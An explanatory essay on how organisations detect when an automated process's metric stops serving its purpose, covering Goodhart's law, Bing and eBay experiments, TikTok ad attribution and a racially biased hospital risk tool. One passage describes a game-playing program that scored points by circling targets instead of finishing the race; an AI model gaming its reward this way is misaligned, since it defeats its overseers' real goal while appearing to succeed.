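# How People Check Whether an Automated Process That Scores Well Still Serves Its Purpose

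## What it means for a metric and a mission to come apart

An automated process is a program or fixed procedure that makes or recommends decisions with little human work on each one. Organisations use such processes to rank search results, set prices, predict risks and approve or refuse claims. They usually guide each process by a number, such as clicks, margin or the share of correct predictions, which stands in for a goal they cannot easily measure. The number can keep improving after it has stopped reflecting that goal. This is harder to check for than a breakdown because the process still scores well.

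Staff are the main cost of a telephone call centre, so many managers track average talk time and the number of calls each agent handles. An agent can improve both figures by solving problems faster or by hanging up on customers. Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, examined the 1999 records of a small call centre at an Israeli bank, where about 450,000 callers that year asked to speak to a person. From January to October, 7% of the calls that agents took lasted less than ten seconds. The centre's manager found that this was mainly because agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The centre took steps to stop this in October, and the share was 2% in November and December. These agents wanted rest and were not trying to meet a target, but Brown and colleagues add that the habit often results from incentive schemes that put too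 much weight on short talk time or the number of calls handled.

A call-centre agent can lower their average call time by hanging up on customers. Ten three-minute calls average three minutes. If the agent drops one of them after five seconds, the average falls to about 2 minutes 43 seconds, and the agent gets through more calls in an hour. Call centres commonly keep only half-hour averages, which make the dropped call look like efficiency. A chart of individual call lengths shows the problem, since hardly anyone can settle a banking question in under ten seconds.

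A metric is the number people use to optimise or judge an automated process. In a bank's call centre, it might be average talk time. The mission, also called strategic intent, is what the organisation wants the process to achieve, such as solving customers' problems at a cost the bank can afford. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something hard to measure. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives examples such as test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. Most metrics are proxies because few missions can be measured directly. As Neth grants, a proxy lets people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure, and problems arise only under certain conditions.

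### Four ways a high score can mislead

A proxy can leave something out. Neth works through a model of this that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In a small version of the model, an organisation values two things, x and y, for a total value of x + y, but it can measure only x. Producing x uses 2^x units of resources, producing y uses 2^y, and 20 units are available. The best mix is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A process that maximises x alone raises x to about 4.25 and cuts y to zero, for a total of 4.25. If the organisation started with 3 of each, its metric has risen from 3 to 4.25 while its total value has fallen from 6 to 4.25.

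If it had started with 2 of each, the same process would have left it slightly better off, at 4.25 instead of 4. So an incomplete proxy doesn't always do harm, and the amount of harm depends on how much of the unmeasured thing there was to lose. In general, if everything competes for the same resources and the optimisation runs to its end, whatever the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. Neth points out that this result applies to the long run and doesn't establish how quickly the decline happens.

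The score can also be wrong as a measurement. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. The gauge is accurate on ordinary days but fails in storms, when its readings matter most. The bank's log had a similar fault, because it recorded customers whom agents had cut off as served.

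A metric can stop tracking the mission when conditions change. People learn that the two are linked by watching them together over some period and within some range, and outside that range the link may not hold. For example, wind speed and height are related in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule fitted to low masts will mislead the builder of a very tall one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that form part of the world they act on, describes how optimisation itself leads out of the familiar range, because the extreme choices that score best lie outside it, while typical choices stay within it. The process can also change the conditions by acting on them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a developer picks a site for its wind and then builds so many windmills there that the wind drops.

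Finally, people or machines can game the score. The usual example is a story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras until residents began breeding the snakes for the money. Machines can game a score without intending to cheat. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) describes a 2016 experiment in which a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to circle through a cluster of targets that kept reappearing. It scored higher than every strategy that finished the course, even though its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished.

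These failures can occur together. The bank's agents could exploit their log only because it was a poor measure to begin with.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. For example, if a central bank notices a steady relation between two economic quantities and starts to base policy on one of them, the relation may break down. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how this remark about monetary policy became a general maxim. Keith Hoskin reformulated it in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997, in a paper on the auditing of British universities.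 People now quote Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant say that writers have applied Goodhart's law so broadly that its meaning is ambiguous, and note that a similar law by the social scientist Donald Campbell, about the corruption of social indicators, arguably came first. They define the effect as the breakdown, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They identify four ways this happens: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, extreme scores lie where the old relationship no longer holds, the organisation's own intervention breaks the link, or someone with other goals breaks it.

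### Why the top scorers disappoint

Errors alone are enough to cause disappointment, and a small example gives its exact size. Suppose that every case has a true value, which nobody can see, and that

score = true value + noise.

If a score is the sum of a case's true value and independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, then a case that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. This is because the true value and the noise have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the score. The chance that the case's true value is 4 or more is about one in 430.

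When the true value and the noise both follow bell curves, the expected true value is the score multiplied by a fraction. That fraction is the variance of the true value (its standard deviation squared) divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. With equal spreads, the fraction is one half. If the noise had half the spread of the true value, the fraction would be 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, and the expected true value for a score of 4 would be 3.2.

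The true values of the top scorers will therefore fall short of their scores on average. The top scorers are still the best picks available, since a score of 4 implies a higher true value than a score of 3. Searching more cases widens the shortfall. With equal spreads, the best of 100 cases will score about 3.5 on average and be worth about 1.8, while the best of 10,000 will score about 5.4 and be worth about 2.7. Litowitz and colleagues, who use the same model, conclude that only a better proxy raises the share of a gain that is real.

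*Embedded Agency* treats selection on a noisy score as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows the spread of the true values and the spread of the errors can shrink the scores to correct for the noise. Organisations seldom know the spread of their own errors, but they can take a second measurement with separate errors. If true values and errors have the same distribution, centred on zero, cases that scored 4 the first time will average 2 the second time, and the drop shows how much of the first score was noise. An independent outcome measure relies on the same reasoning. It measures the mission with data from outside the process, and the process does not optimise it. Litowitz and colleagues hold that recognising when a proxy has diverged from its objective takes judgement that nobody can industrialise, but their model does not establish this. A second measure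 can detect some divergence automatically, though somebody still has to decide what is worth measuring twice.

The halving depends on the bell curves. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. If a typing slip occasionally multiplies a figure in a list by a hundred, the top of the list will consist of typing slips, and a reader can infer almost nothing about true value from a score of 400. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it does damage. An organisation that looks only at the score cannot tell which case it is in.

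### Reviewing cases and reviewing the system

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use common labels for the ways people oversee an automated process. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches the process run and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews results in aggregate. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI have a similar scheme, with "human-in-command" as the third label. Each position makes something harder to see. A person in the loop sees every individual case but not the patterns across them, and Darapaneni and colleagues warn that a person over the loop sees harm to an individual late.

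What the person examines matters more than their position. In case-level review, a person checks single decisions and may override them, which means deciding to depart from what the process recommends. In system-level review, a person checks patterns across many decisions, including whether the metric is the right one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time from systemic oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is doing real-time oversight, while a designer who tracks the system's performance over many patients and retrains it when it drifts is doing systemic oversight.

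Reviewing individual cases can catch a wrong decision, but usually not a wrong metric, which tends to show only in a review of the whole system. Decisions based on a wrong metric seldom look wrong one by one. Each follows correctly from the metric and is defensible alone, but they are all skewed in the same direction. A supervisor at the bank who came upon one nine-second call could ring the customer back, but could not have told from that call whether the cause was the agent's habit or a bad line. Comparing the 7% with the 2% made it possible to tell. Gaube and colleagues make the same point about AI systems in general, whose warning signs may "emerge only at aggregate levels".

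People close to the work can sometimes notice when a metric and a mission diverge. A radiologist who overrides the same kind of error for the fifth time has evidence about the system as well as about the patient. Gaube and colleagues want the people who handle cases to report such evidence to the people who can redesign the tool. Without those reports, the organisation doesn't learn that the error is recurring.

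People who review a whole system need the authority to act on what they find, as well as data. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades using each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements.

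Reviewers' own biases can also mislead them. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) examines surrogation, the tendency of managers to treat a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Surrogation mainly affects people who should question the metric, while automation bias mainly affects people who should question individual decisions.

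When improving a metric stops serving the mission, it helps to ask what the metric showed, what was really happening, what information exposed the gap, and what the organisation did about it. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a recent example that, like the Israeli one, involves a call centre. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, in The Nightly, reported that calls had risen and that managers had used overtime and put team leaders on the phones. Staff knew this from their own shifts, and the technology news site ITPro published their union's account, which contradicted the bank's. In August the bank called the decision an "error" and let the affected staff choose between keeping their jobs and taking voluntary redundancy.

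## Controlled tests of search results at Bing and adverts at eBay

The Commonwealth Bank credited its voice bot with a fall in calls, while its staff saw calls rise. Counting calls before and after the bot arrived could not have shown its effect, because calls also vary with the season, interest rates and other events at the bank. A controlled experiment can separate these causes by assigning cases to two versions of a process, usually at random, and comparing the results. Web companies call this an A/B test. Some users get the existing page (the control), others get a changed page (the treatment), and each user sees the same version on every visit. Because users are assigned at random, large groups will be much alike in everything but the change, and a holiday or a news story affects both equally. The same design can test whether child-protection workers make better decisions with a risk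 score than without one.

Data collected without a randomised experiment can mislead badly. *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments, gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365 subscriptions. Customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and also seldom cancel. The mistake of treating such a correlation as cause and effect is harder to spot when measuring the return on an advert, as eBay discovered.

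A controlled experiment shows which version of a product changes a metric, but not whether changing that metric is worthwhile. In one test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a broken version scored much better than the working one.

### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing test in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's senior executives had its share of all web searches and its revenue per search among their main long-term goals, and many projects had incentives to raise these two measures.

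The experiment's measurements were correct, and the bug did cause both increases. People who don't find what they want type another query. When the ordinary results are bad, the adverts look better by comparison, so people click on more of them, and advertisers pay for each click. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere. They also point out that if these figures were a sound guide, Bing should have made its results worse on purpose.

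To find a better guide, they broke the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't show whether an experiment worked, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session are hard to interpret; a rise may mean that people are struggling, and a fall may mean that they found the answer quickly or gave up. Bing wants few queries per session, provided that people finish what they came to do. Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user the key number to increase, because people come back more often to a search engine that works.

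Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Invented example | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search works | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Bug, at first | 10 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Bug, once users drift away | 9 | 2.2 | 19.8 |

Queries per user rise by 10% and later end slightly below where they started, while sessions per user never rise. In this example, queries per user drop below their original level once sessions per user fall below about 9.1, a loss of roughly one visit in eleven. The damage would take longer to show in revenue. If the bug raised revenue per session by 30%, sessions would have to fall by about 23% before revenue per user returned to its old level.

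### How long users take to leave

The drift in that example is an assumption. The 2012 paper did not measure it, but a separate experiment did. For *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (2013), Song, Shi and Fu enrolled 2.2 million users of a large commercial search engine for 47 days in early 2011 and deliberately gave about half of them worse results by switching them to an older ranking program.

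On the first day, people with the worse results typed 3.66 different queries per session, against 3.57 in the control group. Their sessions per user rose for the first three days and then fell, and the shortfall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. By the end, they had searched on 4.500 days on average, about 0.3% fewer than the control group's 4.515. The time between a user's first and last day of activity was about 11 days in both groups, so Song and colleagues found no sign that people were abandoning the search engine altogether.

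So users do drift away, but slowly, and they gave up far fewer sessions than the one in ten in the invented example. This test made the results only mildly worse, since many popular queries kept the same top three, so the Bing bug may have driven people away faster. In the first three days, sessions per user, the better metric, rose even though the results were worse, so stopping the test then would have been misleading. The share of successful queries, those where the user clicked a result and stayed on it for more than 30 seconds, fell as soon as the results got worse.

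How often such reversals happen matters because companies usually test for a few weeks at most. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 tests reviewed at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The experts named some exceptions: changes to the quality of content, heavy charging in games, and certain pricing tests.

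The Bing bug and a Facebook test both fall under the first exception. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than everyone else after two years. Short tests are therefore least reliable for changes that make a product worse in ways people are slow to notice.

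Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Much of it is expert opinion, there is little systematic public data, and companies mostly run long tests on their biggest changes. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are worthwhile because a company can use them to check whether its short-term metrics predict long-term results.

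Goodhart's law also applies within the testing system. One expert at the workshop described teams that notice that users' activity after 7 days predicts their activity after 60 days, and then send users a notification every 7 days. This raises 7-day activity, but the original link to 60-day activity came from people who returned without being prompted.

Some researchers now want to use language models in place of human users in A/B tests, which would add another unreliable step. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains that the model's clicks would have to predict people's clicks, and people's clicks would have to predict what they do months later, before researchers could learn much about the mission from the test.

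### Overall criteria and guardrails

A company that runs thousands of tests a year needs an overall evaluation criterion, a measure that it agrees on in advance and uses to judge every test, so that it doesn't have to debate what counts as success each time. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that the criterion must be measurable during the test and that there must be reason to think it drives the long-term goal. Profit is unsuitable because a company can raise its prices and look successful for a few weeks. They favour customer lifetime value as the underlying aim. Bing's criterion weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of how well it serves people.

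Weighing revenue against sessions requires somebody to decide how much revenue a lost session is worth. If they set that value too low, the bug would still pass. Kohavi and colleagues had warned in earlier work against any criterion that a team can improve by doing something clearly wrong for the business. Before adopting a metric, people can think of an obviously harmful change and check whether it would raise the metric.

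A guardrail metric is a second measure that must not get worse while the main metric is being improved. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) gives page load time at Microsoft as an example. Almost any new feature slows a page a little, so teams accept small delays but generally don't allow large ones. A guardrail is meant to stop a team from improving its score at the expense of something the score leaves out, and it can do this without measuring the mission.

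Guardrails can raise false alarms. In one test on Microsoft's MSN website, links opened in a new browser tab, and the average loading time of the home page rose by 8.32%, although no page had become slower. In the old version, people returned to the home page with the back button, which loaded it quickly. With the new tabs they no longer needed to, so the average no longer included those fast loads. In another MSN test, staff moved a block of links higher up the page and its click rate fell by 40%. Clicks on the block had risen by 74%, but the page had displayed it three times as often. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always showing the top and bottom of a ratio next to the ratio.

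Good results need more checking than bad ones because people are less willing to question them. Statisticians have a saying, Twyman's law, that any figure that looks interesting is probably wrong. Bing has an alarm that goes off when a test brings in more money than seems plausible. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu, the usual cause is a serious bug, such as software that records the same revenue twice or a page that shows only the adverts.

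In 2012 a real improvement set off the alarm. An employee had suggested longer headlines for adverts, but the idea had waited for more than six months because nobody thought it important. When a developer tried it, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing's staff repeated the experiment several times over a long period, and the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

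This was the best revenue idea in Bing's history, yet the bug had raised revenue per user by more than twice as much. Real gains as large as this idea's come along once every few years, while Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year. Suppose one experiment in a thousand has a bug that inflates revenue. Bing would then see about ten false successes a year and perhaps one real one every three years, so about 97% of the apparent successes of this size would be false. The bug rate is invented, but the reasoning holds whenever large real improvements are rarer than large mistakes. Some surprising figures are real, though, which is why staff check them instead of rejecting them. If Bing's staff had rejected this idea because it set off the alarm, the company would have lost $100 million a year.

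### What happened when eBay switched off its adverts

Unlike Bing's engineers, who had an experiment and needed a better metric, managers at the online marketplace eBay needed an experiment to check a metric that looked excellent.

A search page shows both free results and paid adverts. Advertisers bid for keywords and pay the search engine when somebody clicks. In 2012 eBay was bidding on over 100 million keywords and keyword combinations, far too many for people to handle, so it used algorithms to manage the bids. It updated the bids daily and sent them automatically to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. The usual way to judge such a system is attribution, which credits an advert with the sales that follow a click on it. By this measure eBay's adverts did very well.

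*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports two ways in which researchers at eBay tested this. They began with brand adverts, which appear when somebody searches for the company's name, as in "ebay shoes". In March 2012 eBay stopped buying these on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines but kept buying them on Google, whose traffic served as a comparison. Clicks from Microsoft's search engine fell by 5.6%, mostly because of the season. After the researchers allowed for the trend in the Google and Yahoo traffic, the fall was about 0.5%. Free results captured 99.5% of the clicks that eBay had given up. A footnote gives a slightly higher loss, about 1.5% of the paid clicks.

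The brand test compared one search engine with others and did not assign anyone at random. In a follow-up in January 2013, eBay stopped the adverts in 8 of the 16 German states, which the researchers picked at random, and found no measurable effect on revenue. With only 16 states, the test could easily have missed a small effect, as Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) say in the *Supplement to “Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness”*.

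The larger test covered adverts on keywords that did not include eBay's name, such as "cell phone" or "used gibson les paul". These adverts might tell somebody that eBay sells the thing they want. Google let advertisers bid by region, so the researchers used the 210 media markets into which the ratings company Nielsen divides the United States. They chose 133 at random as candidates, split them into groups of 68 and 65 whose past sales had followed similar patterns, and flipped a coin to decide which group would lose these adverts. For 60 days eBay stopped bidding on these keywords in the 68 markets, which made up about 30% of the country.

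Sales that eBay credited to adverts fell by over 72% in those markets, but total sales hardly changed. The researchers estimated that the adverts raised sales by 0.66%, too little to distinguish from no effect.

Return on investment is the extra revenue divided by the extra spending, minus one, so adverts that exactly pay for themselves return 0%. The revenues and costs of the test regions were confidential under company policy, so Blake and colleagues used public figures of about $2.88 billion a year for eBay's US revenue and about $51 million for its US spending on search adverts. On those figures, 0.66% of revenue is roughly $19 million, so eBay got back about 37 cents for each dollar it spent on the adverts, a return of -63%.

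| How the researchers estimated the return | Return on investment |
|---|---|
| Comparing revenue with spending | over 4,100% |
| The same, allowing for region and date | over 1,400% |
| Experiment | -63% |

The 95% interval for the experimental figure runs from -124% to -3%. A return below -100% would mean that the adverts reduced revenue, which is hardly plausible, so that part of the interval reflects noise in the sales figures. The upper end is just below break-even, which would have required the adverts to raise revenue by about 1.8%. Other calculations in the supplement put the return at -80%. There is very strong evidence that the adverts returned far less than 1,400%, and good but not overwhelming evidence that they lost money.

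### Why the adverts seemed to work

A newspaper advert costs the same however many people respond, but the cost of a search advert depends on how many people click on it, which depends on how many already want to buy something.

In an invented example, 1,000 people buy from eBay in one day, and 300 of them reach the site through an advert. The records credit the adverts with 300 sales. If eBay had switched the adverts off, 297 of those people would have clicked on a free result or typed the address, so the adverts produced only three sales. The next day 2,000 people buy, 600 of them through adverts, and spending on adverts doubles along with sales. An analyst with only these records would conclude that more advertising brings in more business, although the adverts produced only six of the 2,000 sales. Adjusting for date and region removes part of the error, but within each region and day,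 spending still depends on what customers had already decided to do.

Regular customers made this worse. Even people who had bought more than 50 things on eBay in the past year began about 4% of their purchases by clicking an advert. They bought so much that they and other frequent buyers accounted for most of the sales that eBay credited to adverts, and for most of what it spent on adverts.

Counting additional clicks would not have exposed the problem either. When eBay stopped its general adverts, more than half of the lost paid clicks never came back. A study by Google staff had found that 89% of paid clicks across its experiments were additional. Blake and colleagues accept that many of the clicks were additional. But a shopper may go back and forth between Google and eBay several times in one sitting, so eBay can lose some of those clicks without losing the purchase.

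Nobody in the business had much reason to correct the estimate. Blake and colleagues observe that search engines, publishers and the consultants who measure advertising all gain when advertisers spend more. In March 2013 Google advised advertisers to calculate their return by taking the profit from sales made through their adverts, subtracting the cost of the adverts, and dividing by that cost. This method includes sales to customers who would have bought anyway.

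### How far the eBay result carries

The adverts worked for some people, which the average didn't show. They brought in new registered users, raised purchases by people who had bought only one or two things in the previous year, and influenced people who had not bought anything for more than a year. For anyone who bought more often, the effect was close to zero. This fits the view that advertising works by telling people things they didn't know. Instead of stopping the adverts, eBay could also sensibly have tried to show them only to people who didn't know it well.

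The test was also short. A new customer might keep buying for years, and 60 days of sales would capture little of that. Matt Ackley, a former eBay manager who had moved to the advertising-software company Marin Software, raises this objection in Search Engine Land's *eBay’s “Paid Search Is Ineffective” Study Gains Buzz And Skeptics, Again*. He said that eBay used to credit its adverts with part of the lifetime value of new customers, which changed the return a great deal. Blake and colleagues did not calculate lifetime value. They reply that long-term benefits are probably small, because most of the money went on people who knew eBay well and kept visiting without the adverts. That is a reasonable argument about the average benefit, but it doesn't show how much the new customers were worth.

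Search Engine Land also objected that eBay's adverts were unusually bad. The company's automated system had filled in whatever people typed, and so had advertised winning lottery numbers. Better adverts might well have earned more, and Blake and colleagues doubt that their findings apply to small or new companies. But the 4,100% and the -63% are estimates for the same adverts, so the adverts' quality doesn't explain the gap, and the conventional method was still wrong by a wide margin.

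### What other advertisers did

eBay acted on its results. Bing's records show that it returned to buying brand adverts after the test and then dropped them in 2013, apart from one short period. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, used the same kind of records to find out whether anyone else followed. The findings had become public in March 2013, and the Harvard Business Review, the BBC and The Economist all covered them.

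The study covers 1,148 companies from October 2011 to May 2015. A company whose rivals also advertise on its name has a good reason to keep buying the top spot, because a rival there can take a substantial share of the clicks. eBay had no such rivals during its tests. Rao and Simonov therefore compared 395 companies that rarely faced a rival's advert with 145 that nearly always did. Both groups increased advertising on their own names until March 2013. Afterwards the first group's advertising levelled off while the second group's kept rising. Relative to the second group, the first group's advertising fell by about 11%, almost entirely because some companies stopped altogether.

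Companies could also have copied the experiment simply by pausing their adverts for a while. Rao and Simonov looked for sudden large changes in how much each company advertised, and found no increase in them after the news. Such changes were already common, because companies ran deliberate tests or their budgets ran out. Of the 395 companies with few rivals, 72% had at least one such change, which gave them data to estimate the effect of their adverts. Companies whose adverts had almost no effect were just as likely to be advertising in the last months of the study as those whose adverts helped.

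Some of the companies that kept advertising on their own names had good reasons. Rivals were on average 8.4 percentage points more likely to advertise on a company's name when the company itself did not, and for about a third of companies the figure was over 10 points. Companies that faced this threat were less likely to stop. Rao and Simonov suspect that managers' incentives explain why companies without this threat also continued. A test showing that the adverts are useless helps the company, but the manager who bought them may lose budget or have to explain past spending.

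Ordinary reports can make this easy to hide. In an example that Rao and Simonov built from typical figures, a click on a brand advert costs 6 cents and a click on any other advert costs 80 cents. The average click costs 46 cents if a tenth of the searches are for the brand, and 15 cents if half are. A company's search advertising therefore appears cheaper the more it advertises to people already looking for it.

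The incentive explanation is plausible but unproved. Rao and Simonov had no records of what managers knew or told their superiors, and they note that many managers may not have read the news. They also measured visits to the companies' websites, not profits. They do establish that well-publicised evidence changed the behaviour of about one in ten comparable companies and did not lead to more testing.

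### Correcting the daily numbers at TikTok

Adverts are still credited with results they did not cause. In *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, Li, Yuan and colleagues at TikTok (2026) compared the number of new users the company credited to its paid advertising with the number that experiments showed the advertising had added. In the results they publish for two markets, the credited figure was between 179% and 334% too high, which means that between 64% and 77% of the credited users would have joined without the adverts.

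TikTok used experiments to correct its daily figures rather than replace them, because experiments are slow and expensive and cover only some channels at a time. A statistical model learns from past experiments how many new users the adverts really add under various conditions, such as the season and the level of spending. It then estimates that number for each channel and day. Li and colleagues checked the estimates against later experiments that had not been used to train the model. Across 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets, the correction removed about 91% of the error. In the published examples, the corrected figures were within 10% of the experimental ones.

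This independent outcome measure is in regular use, but it still needs upkeep. A new product or a change in the market can break the link that the model has learned, and only new experiments will reveal the break. After TikTok's teams began moving their budgets in line with the corrected figures, the share of credited users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues describe this drop as consistent with the system working. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because they compared the share before and after the change and had no control group.

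## A hospital programme that used cost to stand for illness

TikTok checked its advertising figures against experiments, but existing records can also provide an independent measure of outcomes. Researchers used such records to find a fault in a common tool for choosing hospital patients. The tool accurately ranked people by how much their care was likely to cost, but the hospital wanted to find those with the greatest health needs.

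Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who should get them. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these tools, using records from 2013 to 2015 at a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white.

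The software gave each patient a yearly risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, which list age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically picked out patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

### Why cost seemed a sensible proxy

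Health has no single measure, but the developer needed one quantity for the software to predict, so it chose the total cost of a patient's care over the coming year. Insurance claims record costs in detail, sicker patients usually cost more to treat, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Most of the industry did the same. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

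The software predicted cost well for both groups. Its scores were roughly calibrated across the two, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score had similar average costs the following year. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital picked people automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At the same scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

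Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference averaged $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. In an invented example, a hospital spends $3,000 a year per condition on white patients and $2,400 on Black patients. Software that predicts cost perfectly gives the same score, $12,000, to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. If the programme takes everyone who scores $12,000 or more, it admits the white patient with four conditions but not a Black patient with four, who scores $9,600. More accurate cost predictions would not help, because they would still reflect the lower spending on Black patients.

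Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance doesn't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other causes identified in earlier research, including problems with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. They did not measure how much each contributed. Black patients had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

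### How the researchers found the gap

Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients on average, so they needed more places in the programme than their scores, costs and share of the sample suggest. Their average score was slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), and they cost more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They made up 11.9% of the sample and 19.2% of the people enrolled, so somebody checking whether they were getting their share of places might have concluded that they were getting more.

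A dashboard comparing predicted with actual costs could not have shown the problem either, because the costs were distorted. Obermeyer and colleagues got an independent measure of health by linking each score to the patient's medical records, including diagnoses, laboratory tests and blood pressure readings. They then compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. Outsiders can rarely do this because companies keep such software private, but this hospital's data included the software's inputs, its predictions and the patients' outcomes.

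Medical records also miss illness in people who don't see a doctor. If Black patients get less care, more of their illnesses probably go undiagnosed, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. The programme could also have distorted the comparison by improving the health of those it enrolled, but the researchers tested for this and ruled out a large effect.

To show the size of the gap in terms of programme places, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two people to be swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the line rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better tool could not be expected to reach 46.5%, because the simulation used the illnesses people turned out to have, which software cannot predict with certainty.

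### Predicting something else from the same data

The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The second model predicted avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table covers the 3% of patients each model scored highest, in data kept out of training.

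| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the quantity it was trained to predict, so comparing their accuracy cannot settle which quantity to choose. Someone has to decide what the programme is for. The first model is best for finding the most expensive patients. If the aim is to find the sickest, the third finds about 40% more of the illness than the first and nearly doubles the share of Black patients.

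There is also a good case for using avoidable cost as the target. According to the evidence, these programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they raise spending on some other things, such as primary care and help at home. So even a hospital that cares about money could have chosen a better target than total cost.

### What the doctors changed

The software did not make the final decision for most patients. Doctors received information from the records and claims of patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could enrol them, so the doctors' knowledge might have corrected the scores. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by comparing the patients who were enrolled, about 1,300 of roughly 100,000 yearly patient records, with the patients other rules would have picked.

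| Way of choosing the same number of patients | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among people with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among people with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
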